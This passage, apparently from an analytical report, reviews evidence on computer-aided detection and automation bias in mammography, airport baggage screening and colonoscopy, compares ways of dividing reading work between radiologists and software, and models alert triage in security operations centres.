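Diagnostic Imaging reported that many radiologists rejected the 2007 results. They pointed out that the software was an old version and that some users had only a few months' experience with it. Nishikawa objected most to the comparison between the seven facilities with CAD and the 36 without, which had different radiologists and patients. That comparison had produced the study's worst result for CAD, an area under the ROC curve of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, and he thought the curve looked wrong. Yee adds in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* that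 radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms. Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, published a rebuttal in 2008 based on 231,221 mammograms, in which CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls.

Fenton replied that the favourable studies may have measured CAD used as instructed, while his measured it as radiologists used it in practice. He suspected that some were dropping their own suspicions when the software marked nothing. D'Orsi, a radiologist and one of Fenton's co-authors, mentioned anecdotal reports that some radiologists were treating CAD as the first reader. If so, the dispute was partly about whether to judge the software or how people used it, and the second matters more to a manager.

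A larger study, led by Lehman and published in 2015, addressed several of the objections. It used digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 without. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The researchers also compared 107 radiologists' own readings with and without CAD. The table shows the rates from the 2007 and 2015 studies, along with d′ and the criterion calculated from those rates.

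| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Seven facilities after CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 2015 study, without CAD | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| 2015 study, with CAD | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| 107 radiologists, without CAD | 89.6% | 89.6% | | 2.52 | 0.00 |
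| 107 radiologists, with CAD | 83.3% | 90.7% | | 2.29 | 0.18 |

The last two rows are the most worrying. The same radiologists missed 17% of cancers with CAD and 10% without it, and their odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53). We would expect this if they had stopped looking carefully at unmarked areas. However, the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), and the researchers advised caution. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

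Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, makes a subtler objection to all studies that compare sensitivity between separate groups of women. Suppose a centre finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 women develop cancer after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 80%. With CAD, the centre finds 100 more cancers, which radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening. Measured sensitivity rises only to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100), although the centre is finding 12.5% more cancers. Those 100 cancers were there before CAD too, but the centre counted the women as correctly cleared. If it had counted them as misses, its original sensitivity would have been 72.7%.

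The arithmetic is right, but if CAD had helped, other measures should have shown it. Levman recommends checking the number of cancers found in the first round with new software. This hardly changed at the seven facilities, though there were too few cancers to rule out a 12.5% rise. Without CAD, some of the extra cancers would have appeared between screenings, so CAD should have reduced interval cancers. The 2015 study found 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without. Earlier detection should also have produced smaller, less advanced tumours, but Fenton and colleagues found no such shift in 2011, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*. CAD may have helped some careful users, but a large benefit in ordinary practice is hard to reconcile with all these results.

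None of these studies shows whether CAD made reading faster. Lehman told HealthDay that her team had not looked at speed (*Computer-Aided Mammograms May Not Be Worth the Cost*). Randomised trials could have separated the software's effect from differences between clinics, but the main one of that era, Britain's CADET II, compared one reader using CAD with two readers, so it could not isolate the software's effect. Newer software has produced better results in a Swedish trial, but that trial also changed how many people read each mammogram.

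### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can measure automation bias more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard American scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

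When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the right category for a mammogram about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

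These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same recall decision.

An experiment in Milan tested whether radiologists are less likely to be misled by an AI system's advice if they see it only after making their own judgement. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the system's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before judging. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct judgement for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (34%), so judging first gave little protection.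 The second figure may be more troubling, since some radiologists who saw the advice before judging might have chosen the wrong category without it. Showing which parts of the image had influenced the software roughly halved both rates, according to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*.

Pathologists seem to have changed their minds less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an online experiment in which wrong advice overturned correct estimates of tumour content in 7% of consultations. The very different rates in these experiments show how much automation bias depends on the task, the errors researchers choose and how they count it.

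### Searching less where nothing is marked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham used the real mistakes of a commercial detector in *Automation bias in action*. Ten British readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the detector, then again with it at least six weeks later. The set contained 40 cancers, 14 of which the detector had missed. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the detector to 39% with it. Their eyes also fixed on fewer places per second.

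Even when the software wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women, the readers' specificity on those mammograms rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. One possible reason is that each mark carried a suspicion score from 10 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software made three marks, the highest scoring 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without the software, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

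The large fall in sensitivity applies only to cancers the software misses. If the software missed a tenth of all cancers, a drop of 32 percentage points on those would lower overall sensitivity by about 3 points. Readers would make up the loss if the software raised their sensitivity to the other cancers by slightly more than that. One weakness of the experiment is that everyone read without the software first. Another is that the readers had little experience of using AI, which *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists as a limitation. More experienced readers might trust the software less because they had learned how often it misses a cancer, or more because they had rarely seen it fail.

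Other eye-tracking results suggest that the same narrowing of attention can help readers. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that the radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more time looking at real lesions. HealthManagement's *Sharper Screening* reports that their eyes also covered a smaller area of the breast. This narrower search is efficient when the software has marked the right place, but it risks missing a cancer elsewhere when the software is wrong. Readings took 30.8 seconds with the software and 29.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

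Experience seems to protect people better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without software, but only 23% when the software had made a false mark on them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it, but nothing prompts a second look at a cancer that the software has missed. Even the long-serving readers in Nottingham missed more of the cancers that the software had missed.

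Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But they found that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Some of that difference may arise because mammograms with more marks are harder to read. If the marks slow readers down, a more sensitive setting would offset some of the time the software was supposed to save.

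### Marks that distract from another target

A detector built for one kind of target can also make people miss another. At airports, explosives detectors put a frame around suspicious areas of an X-ray image, and officers must search the same image for guns and knives. Huegli and colleagues analysed the decisions of 99 professional officers, who each judged 534 bags with up to 15 seconds per bag. Their simulated detector marked 48 of 64 bombs and made 32 wrong marks. The wrong marks were all on harmless bags for one group of officers, and all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for another. A mixed group had 16 of each.

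Officers whose detector wrongly marked only harmless bags found about 8 percentage points more of the knives than the other officers. The effect was less clear for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise. In the group with only misplaced marks, half of the bags with knives had one. If those marks affected only the search of the bags they appeared on, they lowered the share of knives found in those bags by about 16 percentage points.

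The mixed group did no better with knives, although only a quarter of its knife bags had a misplaced mark. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the other officers learned to use the detector's mistakes. For them, a wrong mark always meant the bag held a weapon somewhere else. Officers at a real airport can't use that clue, because most wrong marks there are on harmless bags.

The officers used their own judgment as well as the detector's marks. They complied far more often with correct marks than with wrong ones, and they found at least 90% of the bombs, although the detector marked only 75%. They may have missed knives because they examined the framed area, decided it was harmless and stopped searching. But they took about as long in every group, so they may instead have spent time on the framed area that they would otherwise have spent searching the rest of the bag.

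Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every marked bag for a further search, while officers continue to inspect the images for all kinds of weapon. An officer could then no longer let a bag through by wrongly dismissing a mark. This would mean more searches of harmless bags, up to 7 in every 100 at this detector's false-alarm rate, though newer detectors based on CT scans may bring the figure below 5.

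### Loss of unaided skill

Months of work with a detector might also make people worse at searching without one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks such growths. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software.

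In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. With the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance. The software may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or heavier workloads and different patients may have lowered detection both with and without it.

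Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to searching less carefully, a habit they could correct more easily. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, at the same workload, and then test both groups without the software.

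## Who reads which cases: ways of dividing work between people and machine

The table lists five ways to divide the reading between people and software in breast screening. Without software, two radiologists would together make 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women.

| Arrangement | Steps | Human readings per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Marks after an unaided reading | A radiologist reads the mammogram and records a decision, then looks at the software's marks and may revise it | 2,000 with two radiologists, 1,000 with one |
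| Marks during the reading | A radiologist sees the images and the marks together and makes one decision | 2,000 with two radiologists, 1,000 with one |
| Machine as second reader | One radiologist and the software decide separately, and people settle the disagreements | 1,000 |
| Triage to one or two readers | The software scores every mammogram, then one radiologist reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores | 1,100 if a tenth go to two radiologists |
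| Machine clearance | The software passes the lowest-scoring mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest | 800 if the software clears 60% |

Settling disagreements, usually called arbitration, adds to all these numbers.

Showing radiologists the detector's marks while they read doesn't reduce the number of readings, and it seems to have little effect on their length. In a laboratory test cited by Schiaffino and colleagues, the marks raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Readings took nearly two and a half minutes on average, and the averages with and without marks differed by no more than three seconds. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) found only two suitable studies from ordinary screening. Together they suggested that radiologists found 31% more cancers with the marks, but the true effect could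 be anything from a 10% fall to a 91% rise.

### Combining two readers

Suppose two readers, human or machine, each have a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. The programme can recall a woman if either reader flags her mammogram, or only if both do.

If a flag from either reader is enough for recall, the programme misses a cancer only when both readers miss it. This happens in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cases, so sensitivity rises to 93.75%. A healthy woman is not recalled only if both readers pass her, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 5.91%. If the programme requires both flags, sensitivity falls to 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% and the false-alarm rate to 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%.

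The next table gives the results for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. In the last row, a third independent reader with the same error rates settles disagreements.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 75% | 3% | 2.6 | 15 | 298 |
| Recall if either flags | 94% | 5.9% | 3.1 | 4 | 587 |
| Recall only if both flag | 56% | 0.09% | 3.3 | 26 | 9 |
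| Third reader settles disagreements | 84% | 0.26% | 3.8 | 9 | 26 |

Adding a second reader improves discrimination as well as changing the criterion. A single reader could also reach 94% sensitivity by flagging more readily, but only at a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Arbitration does best in this example, although the third reader has to look at about 600 of the 10,000 mammograms. In practice these would be the hardest ones, so the third reader would do worse on them than on an average mammogram.

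Real readers also share many of their errors, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. Suppose neither reader can see 6 of the 60 cancers, and each finds 45 of the other 54. Each still has a sensitivity of 75%, but together they now miss 7.5 cancers on average instead of 3.75, even if either flag is enough. In general, if each reader has a miss rate m and their misses have a correlation ρ, the share of cancers that both miss is

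m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 25%, this share is 6.25% when ρ is zero and 12.5% when ρ is one third, as in the example. When ρ is 1, it is 25%, because the second reader catches nothing that the first missed.

Requiring both readers to flag a case prevents fewer false alarms when they make the same mistakes. If 1% of healthy women have harmless tissue that both readers always flag, this rule produces about 103 false alarms instead of 9. A machine that makes different mistakes from a radiologist could therefore be a better partner than a second radiologist of equal skill.

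### One reader with the older software

British researchers began asking in the early 2000s whether CAD could replace the second radiologist. At St George's Hospital in London, 12 readers looked at mammograms from 6,111 women, first without CAD and then with its marks. Ridley (2005), in *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection*, reports that reading took 25 seconds without CAD and 45 with it. Two unaided readings would take 50 seconds, so a single reading with CAD would save about five seconds of reading, but the researchers estimated that the change would increase the total time required.

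Computer-aided detection (CAD) raised a single reader's sensitivity from 90.2% to 91.5%, while a second reader raised it to 98.4%. The software had marked 84% of the cancers, but when it correctly marked cancers that readers had missed, they ignored or overruled 78% of those marks. Readers saw about 180 false marks for every true one.

AuntMinnie's *Jury is still out on U.K. CAD utilization* describes the Computer Aided Detection Evaluation Trial (CADET) as a separate study by the universities of Aberdeen and Manchester. Eight radiologists used CAD to reread 10,267 mammograms from 1996, each originally read by two people. *CAD boosts single reading of mammograms* (Ridley, 2006) reports that one reader with CAD flagged 49.1% of the cancers, against 42.6% for the original pairs, but recalls rose from 6.5% to 8.6%. The comparison favoured CAD because the later readers knew that the set contained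 extra cancers and that their decisions would affect nobody, which probably made them readier to flag cases.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports CADET II, which tested computer-aided detection (CAD) during real screening. The researchers enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres. For 28 of every 30 women, two people read the mammogram without CAD and another person read it with CAD, so the researchers could compare both arrangements on the same women.

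Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). If the 227 were all the cancers that either arrangement found, each found nearly 30 that the other missed. The single reader with CAD recalled about five more women in every 1,000 than the two readers did (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

Gilbert, who led the trial, said in Cancer Research UK's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors workload* (2008) that she expected computer reading to let the same number of experts read more mammograms in a given time. She hoped the health service could use the extra capacity to invite younger and older women.

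Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used the trial's data to compare one reader using CAD with two readers. CAD was more expensive overall because equipment, training and tests for the additional recalled women cost more than the programme saved on readers. The extra cost was £227 per 1,000 women in the busiest British units and £590 in the quietest, according to the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. In 2012 Azavedo, in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, still judged the evidence insufficient to decide whether the two arrangements were equivalent.

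### The machine as second reader

Newer software can make its own recall decision instead of prompting a person. When Lunit's detector read alongside two radiologists in Stockholm, the software and one radiologist found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, according to figures that Sossavi and colleagues collected. Replacing one radiologist with the software would have halved the radiologists' readings and cut consensus discussions by 21%. All three readers together would have found about 269 cancers, but with 38% more discussions and no fewer readings by radiologists.

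Other studies suggest that disagreements can use up much of the time saved. In two large simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, replacing one reader with software roughly quadrupled the number of cases needing arbitration. A German simulation left out arbitration and counted every woman flagged by either the software or one radiologist. The share of women potentially recalled nearly doubled, from 13% to 25%, but the number of cancers detected did not rise.

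Google and several British health service organisations published two studies of Google's mammography software in March 2026. In the first, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the software on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services. They counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening, many of which nobody could have seen earlier, so sensitivity looks low for both the software and the human readers. The software flagged 54.1% of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, while the original first reader flagged 43.7% with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.7 for the software and 1.5 for the reader.

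If their misses had been independent, at least one of them would have flagged about 74% of the cancers. At the two services in the second study, the actual figure was 65%. The comparison is rough because the 74% comes from all five services, but shared misses would produce a gap in this direction.

In the second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers worked in pairs to arbitrate real cases. In one arm, the pairs saw the original decisions of two people. In the other, they saw one person's decision and the software's decision and marks. The table gives results for the 45,602 women whose mammograms the software could process.

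| | Two people | One person and the software |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before arbitration | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Sensitivity if either flag counts | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| False-alarm rate if either flag counts | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| False-alarm rate after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The software seemed to offer a large gain in sensitivity before arbitration, but almost none of it remained afterwards. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer, most of whose cancers had appeared between screenings or at the next one. They had good reason to be sceptical, because the software had also wrongly flagged 3,124 women, and they correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them.

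Some of the 93 were not real chances to find a cancer. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the software had not marked the right place. The arbitrators also often had earlier mammograms for comparison, which the software did not use. An area that looks suspicious in one image is less worrying if it looked the same three years before.

Simulations that leave out arbitration may overstate how many extra cancers the software finds. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with software, they counted 18% to 20% more cancers before arbitration. When people made the final decisions at two of the same services, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

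The time saved was also smaller than the drop in readings suggests. The software could not handle about 9% of mammograms, such as those of women with implants, so two people would still have to read them, which lowers the reduction in readings to 46%. Arbitration also takes longer than ordinary reading. Warren and colleagues assume it takes five times as long and report savings of 36% and 44% of reading time at the two services, figures repeated in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026). But on that assumption, the counts in Warren and colleagues' paper give savings of only about a third at each service. Kelly and colleagues calculated 32% across all five services.

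### When the software recalls too many women

Kelly and colleagues also ran the software on new mammograms at 12 London sites in two screening services during the winter of 2023–24. Staff never saw its decisions, so it did not affect care. The researchers wanted its recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers.

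The researchers then raised the score at which the software flagged a mammogram. Its recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, two points above the human rate and just within the limit. It was still 10% at the second service, more than five points above the human rate.

The software still separated cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, counting only cancers found at that screening. It was flagging too readily because the researchers had chosen its criterion using images from about 2016, and the services had since changed some X-ray machines. Among the old mammograms, it flagged 10.9% of those from a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those from an older model by the same manufacturer. The human readers had also become stricter.

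In a live programme, the excess flags would have gone to arbitration and used up the time that the software was meant to save.

A programme can also use software to add a check without removing any human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which the software picked out 1,345 mammograms for an extra human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, so each extra cancer took about 122 reviews and five recalls. Most reviews took no longer than a normal reading. With a stricter criterion, the software would have sent 896 mammograms for review and still picked out 10 of the 11 cancers.

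### Triage to one or two readers

The Swedish trial MASAI used a score from the Transpara software to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the software's marks only on mammograms scoring 8 or higher. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

About a tenth of mammograms score 10, so this plan requires about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45%. The trial's actual reduction was 44%, nearly all of it from dropping the second reader for nine mammograms in ten.

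*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of the MASAI trial, in which nearly 106,000 women were randomly assigned to the two groups. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new arrangement was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The main outcome was interval cancers, and the margin was a 20% increase.

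| | With software | Two radiologists without software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software group could plausibly have had anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so the trial met its criterion, but it did not prove that the software reduces interval cancers. Even with this many women, there were only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

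Sensitivity rose by nearly seven percentage points, mostly because screening found more cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found with the software and 262 without, matching the 29% increase reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Interval cancers fell by only about 11. If they had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

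Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Two results suggest that the gain extended beyond harmless disease. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the ducts, and the software group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues only describe the difference in large cancers, because the trial was too small to test it properly.

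MASAI is the best evidence that a programme can use far fewer human readings without losing sensitivity, but it can't show which part of the arrangement was responsible. The radiologists saw marks on the riskier mammograms and knew roughly how suspicious each one was, and cancer was far more common among the mammograms scoring 10 than in ordinary reading. Any of these could have helped them find more cancers. A programme that cut the number of readers but left out the marks might not get the same result.

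### Clearing cases without a human reading

Machine clearance works like the rule that requires both flags. The programme recalls a woman only if the software does not clear her mammogram and the radiologists then flag it. If the software wrongly clears 2% of cancers and the radiologists find 80% of the rest, the programme's sensitivity is 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4%, and better radiologists could raise it to at most 98%. The rule also prevents false alarms among healthy women whose mammograms the software clears, because the programme does not recall them.

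The German study PRAIM estimated the effect of clearance but did not remove any readings in practice. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram. For each mammogram, each radiologist could choose whether to use a viewer made by Vara, a company where three of the paper's authors worked.

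The viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal before the radiologist opened them. On the most suspicious ones, it displayed an alert with the suspicious area marked, but only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal. Eisemann and colleagues counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the viewer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000 women). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The adjustment made a large difference, because the unadjusted cancer rates were closer, at 6.4 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other, and the unadjusted recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 against 38.4.

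Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust their results because some radiologists preferred the viewer for mammograms tagged as normal and their usual software for the others. The results held up under several alternative methods. Still, no adjustment can account for everything radiologists may have noticed when choosing which software to use, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

The alerts provide more direct evidence of a benefit. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

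Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms tagged as normal. The number of readings would have fallen by the same percentage, and the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected and 15% fewer recalls than the comparison group.

In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, about 1% of all the cancers they found. Clearance would have missed those 20 at that screening but avoided 1,905 recalls, about 95 for each missed cancer. If both readers took the average 39 seconds that the viewer recorded for such mammograms, they spent roughly 170 hours reading for each cancer found. For the other mammograms, they spent about two and a half hours per cancer.

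Those 20 are only the cancers that people found. The tagged mammograms may have contained others that the radiologists also missed, perhaps partly because of the tag. Data on interval cancers would reveal some of them, but Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have that data.

In Córdoba, Elías-Cabot and her colleagues tested clearance more directly in the AITIC trial, published in March 2026. They applied two arrangements in parallel to the mammograms of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software. In the other, the software cleared the mammograms it rated as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

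With clearance, the radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower. They found 15.2% more cancers, or 7.3 per 1,000 women compared with 6.3, but the recall rate rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The trial's abstract reports that the new arrangement did not meet the limit the researchers had set for the increase in recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports that it did.

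There were roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found, about the same as the seven or eight recalls per cancer under standard reading. A programme might well accept that trade if it had enough clinic time for the additional women. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles. Workload still fell by 65.5% with tomosynthesis.

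Clearance alone can only lower recalls, because it removes chances to flag a mammogram. The PRAIM and AITIC results seem to conflict on whether it raises or lowers them, but the extra recalls in AITIC must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with the software's help. A programme that wanted fewer recalls could therefore keep clearance and change how it used the software's marks.

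### When the machine has the final say

At an airport, officers can be allowed to overrule a detector's alarm, or the alarm can send the bag straight to a manual search. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared these options in experiments with professional officers from two international airports. In one condition, officers judged an explosives detector's alarms on the screen. In another, every alarm counted as a decision to search, whatever the officer would have decided. The experiments also tested officers working without the detector.

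Detection was best when officers could not overrule the machine's alarms. False alarms were slightly more common then, but Hättenschwiler and colleagues considered the increase acceptable for an airport. Officers who judged the alarms themselves probably dismissed some true ones, as the mammogram arbitrators did.

The detector's value also depended on who used it. Officers with less than a year's experience found many more complete bombs and bare explosives with its help. Experienced officers were already good at finding complete bombs and improved only at finding bare explosives, which lack the wires and other parts that an officer can recognise.

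Breast screening programmes could adopt the same rule by recalling every woman whom the software or the first reader flags. On Warren and colleagues' figures, sensitivity would rise from 49% to 65%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 3.2% to 11.8%, or about 33 extra false alarms for each extra cancer flagged. Some of those cancers would still go undiagnosed because the software had marked the wrong place. Airport staff can settle a false alarm by opening the bag, but a woman recalled for a false alarm has to return to a clinic and may need a biopsy, so screening programmes have more reason to pay for arbitration.

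### Fewer readings, not faster ones

Nearly all the savings in these breast screening studies came from removing human readings. MASAI dropped the second reader for most women, the British studies replaced the second reader with software, and in AITIC no person read most of the mammograms. None of the trials had radiologists read faster and then measured what they missed.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the viewer had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Sossavi and colleagues describe this as a 43% fall in reading time, but Eisemann and colleagues did not measure reading times without the viewer. The mammograms tagged as normal were easier to read, and radiologists would probably have read them faster even without the tag.

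Even a large cut in readings may save radiologists little time. In Norway, reading screening mammograms took up about 9% of breast radiologists' working days in 2024, according to Hovda and colleagues. Cutting readings by 44%, as in MASAI, would free about 4% of their time if every reading took equally long. In lung screening, staff report mixed effects on workload from software that assesses growths on scans. Of the 34 who answered a question about it in *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 17 had seen no change and 11 had seen a reduction.

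Based on PRAIM's reading times, clearing the mammograms tagged as normal would also raise the average reading time from about 51 seconds to 67, so the programme would save a little over two fifths of its reading time rather than 56.7%. If a manager kept the old target for readings per hour, radiologists would have to spend about a quarter less time on each of the remaining, harder mammograms.

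## When there are more alerts than people to check them

Radiologists could read every mammogram given enough time, but a large company's computer network produces more activity than people could ever review. Software therefore examines all of it, and people look only at the events that raise an alert. Banks search for money laundering in the same way. An attack that raises no alert is missed, as a cancer is when software wrongly clears a mammogram. An attack can also be missed if nobody has time to check the alert it raised.

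### How many alerts people can check

In a security operations centre, analysts watch an organisation's network for attacks and decide whether to close each alert or pass it on for deeper investigation. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a centre that receives thousands of raw alerts a day and still has hundreds of high-priority ones left after filtering and removing duplicates. More than half of a random sample of 596 alerts were of a kind the centre had never seen, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with. In a user study, analysts took 10 to 20 minutes over each high-severity alert.

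The share of alerts that analysts can check is

share checked = analysts' minutes available ÷ (number of alerts × minutes per alert).

If a centre receives 300 high-priority alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, two analysts working eight hours without a break would check 64, or 21%. Checking all 300 would take more than nine analysts. If an attack is among the other 79%, what happens to it depends on what the centre does with unchecked alerts.

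### A model of limited checking

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a network in which 2% of events are attacks. Three detectors together flag 98.4% of the attacks and 14.3% of the harmless events. Analysts confirm 90% of the true alerts they check and 5% of the false ones. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has tested the model against real incidents.

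In 10,000 events, the detectors would flag 197 of the 200 attacks and about 1,400 of the 9,800 harmless events, so roughly one alert in eight is real. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that software acts on every unchecked alert, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network. If analysts check a share p of the alerts, chosen at random, then

attacks caught = 0.984 × [0.90p + (1 − p)]

harmless events acted on = 0.143 × [0.05p + (1 − p)]

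A centre could instead drop the alerts that nobody checks. This removes the terms in (1 − p), leaving 0.984 × 0.90p and 0.143 × 0.05p. The table compares the two rules. The figures for dropped alerts are new calculations from the same inputs.

| Unchecked alerts | Share checked | Attacks caught | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts on them | 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| Software acts on them | 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
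| Centre drops them | 12% | 10.6% | 0.09% |
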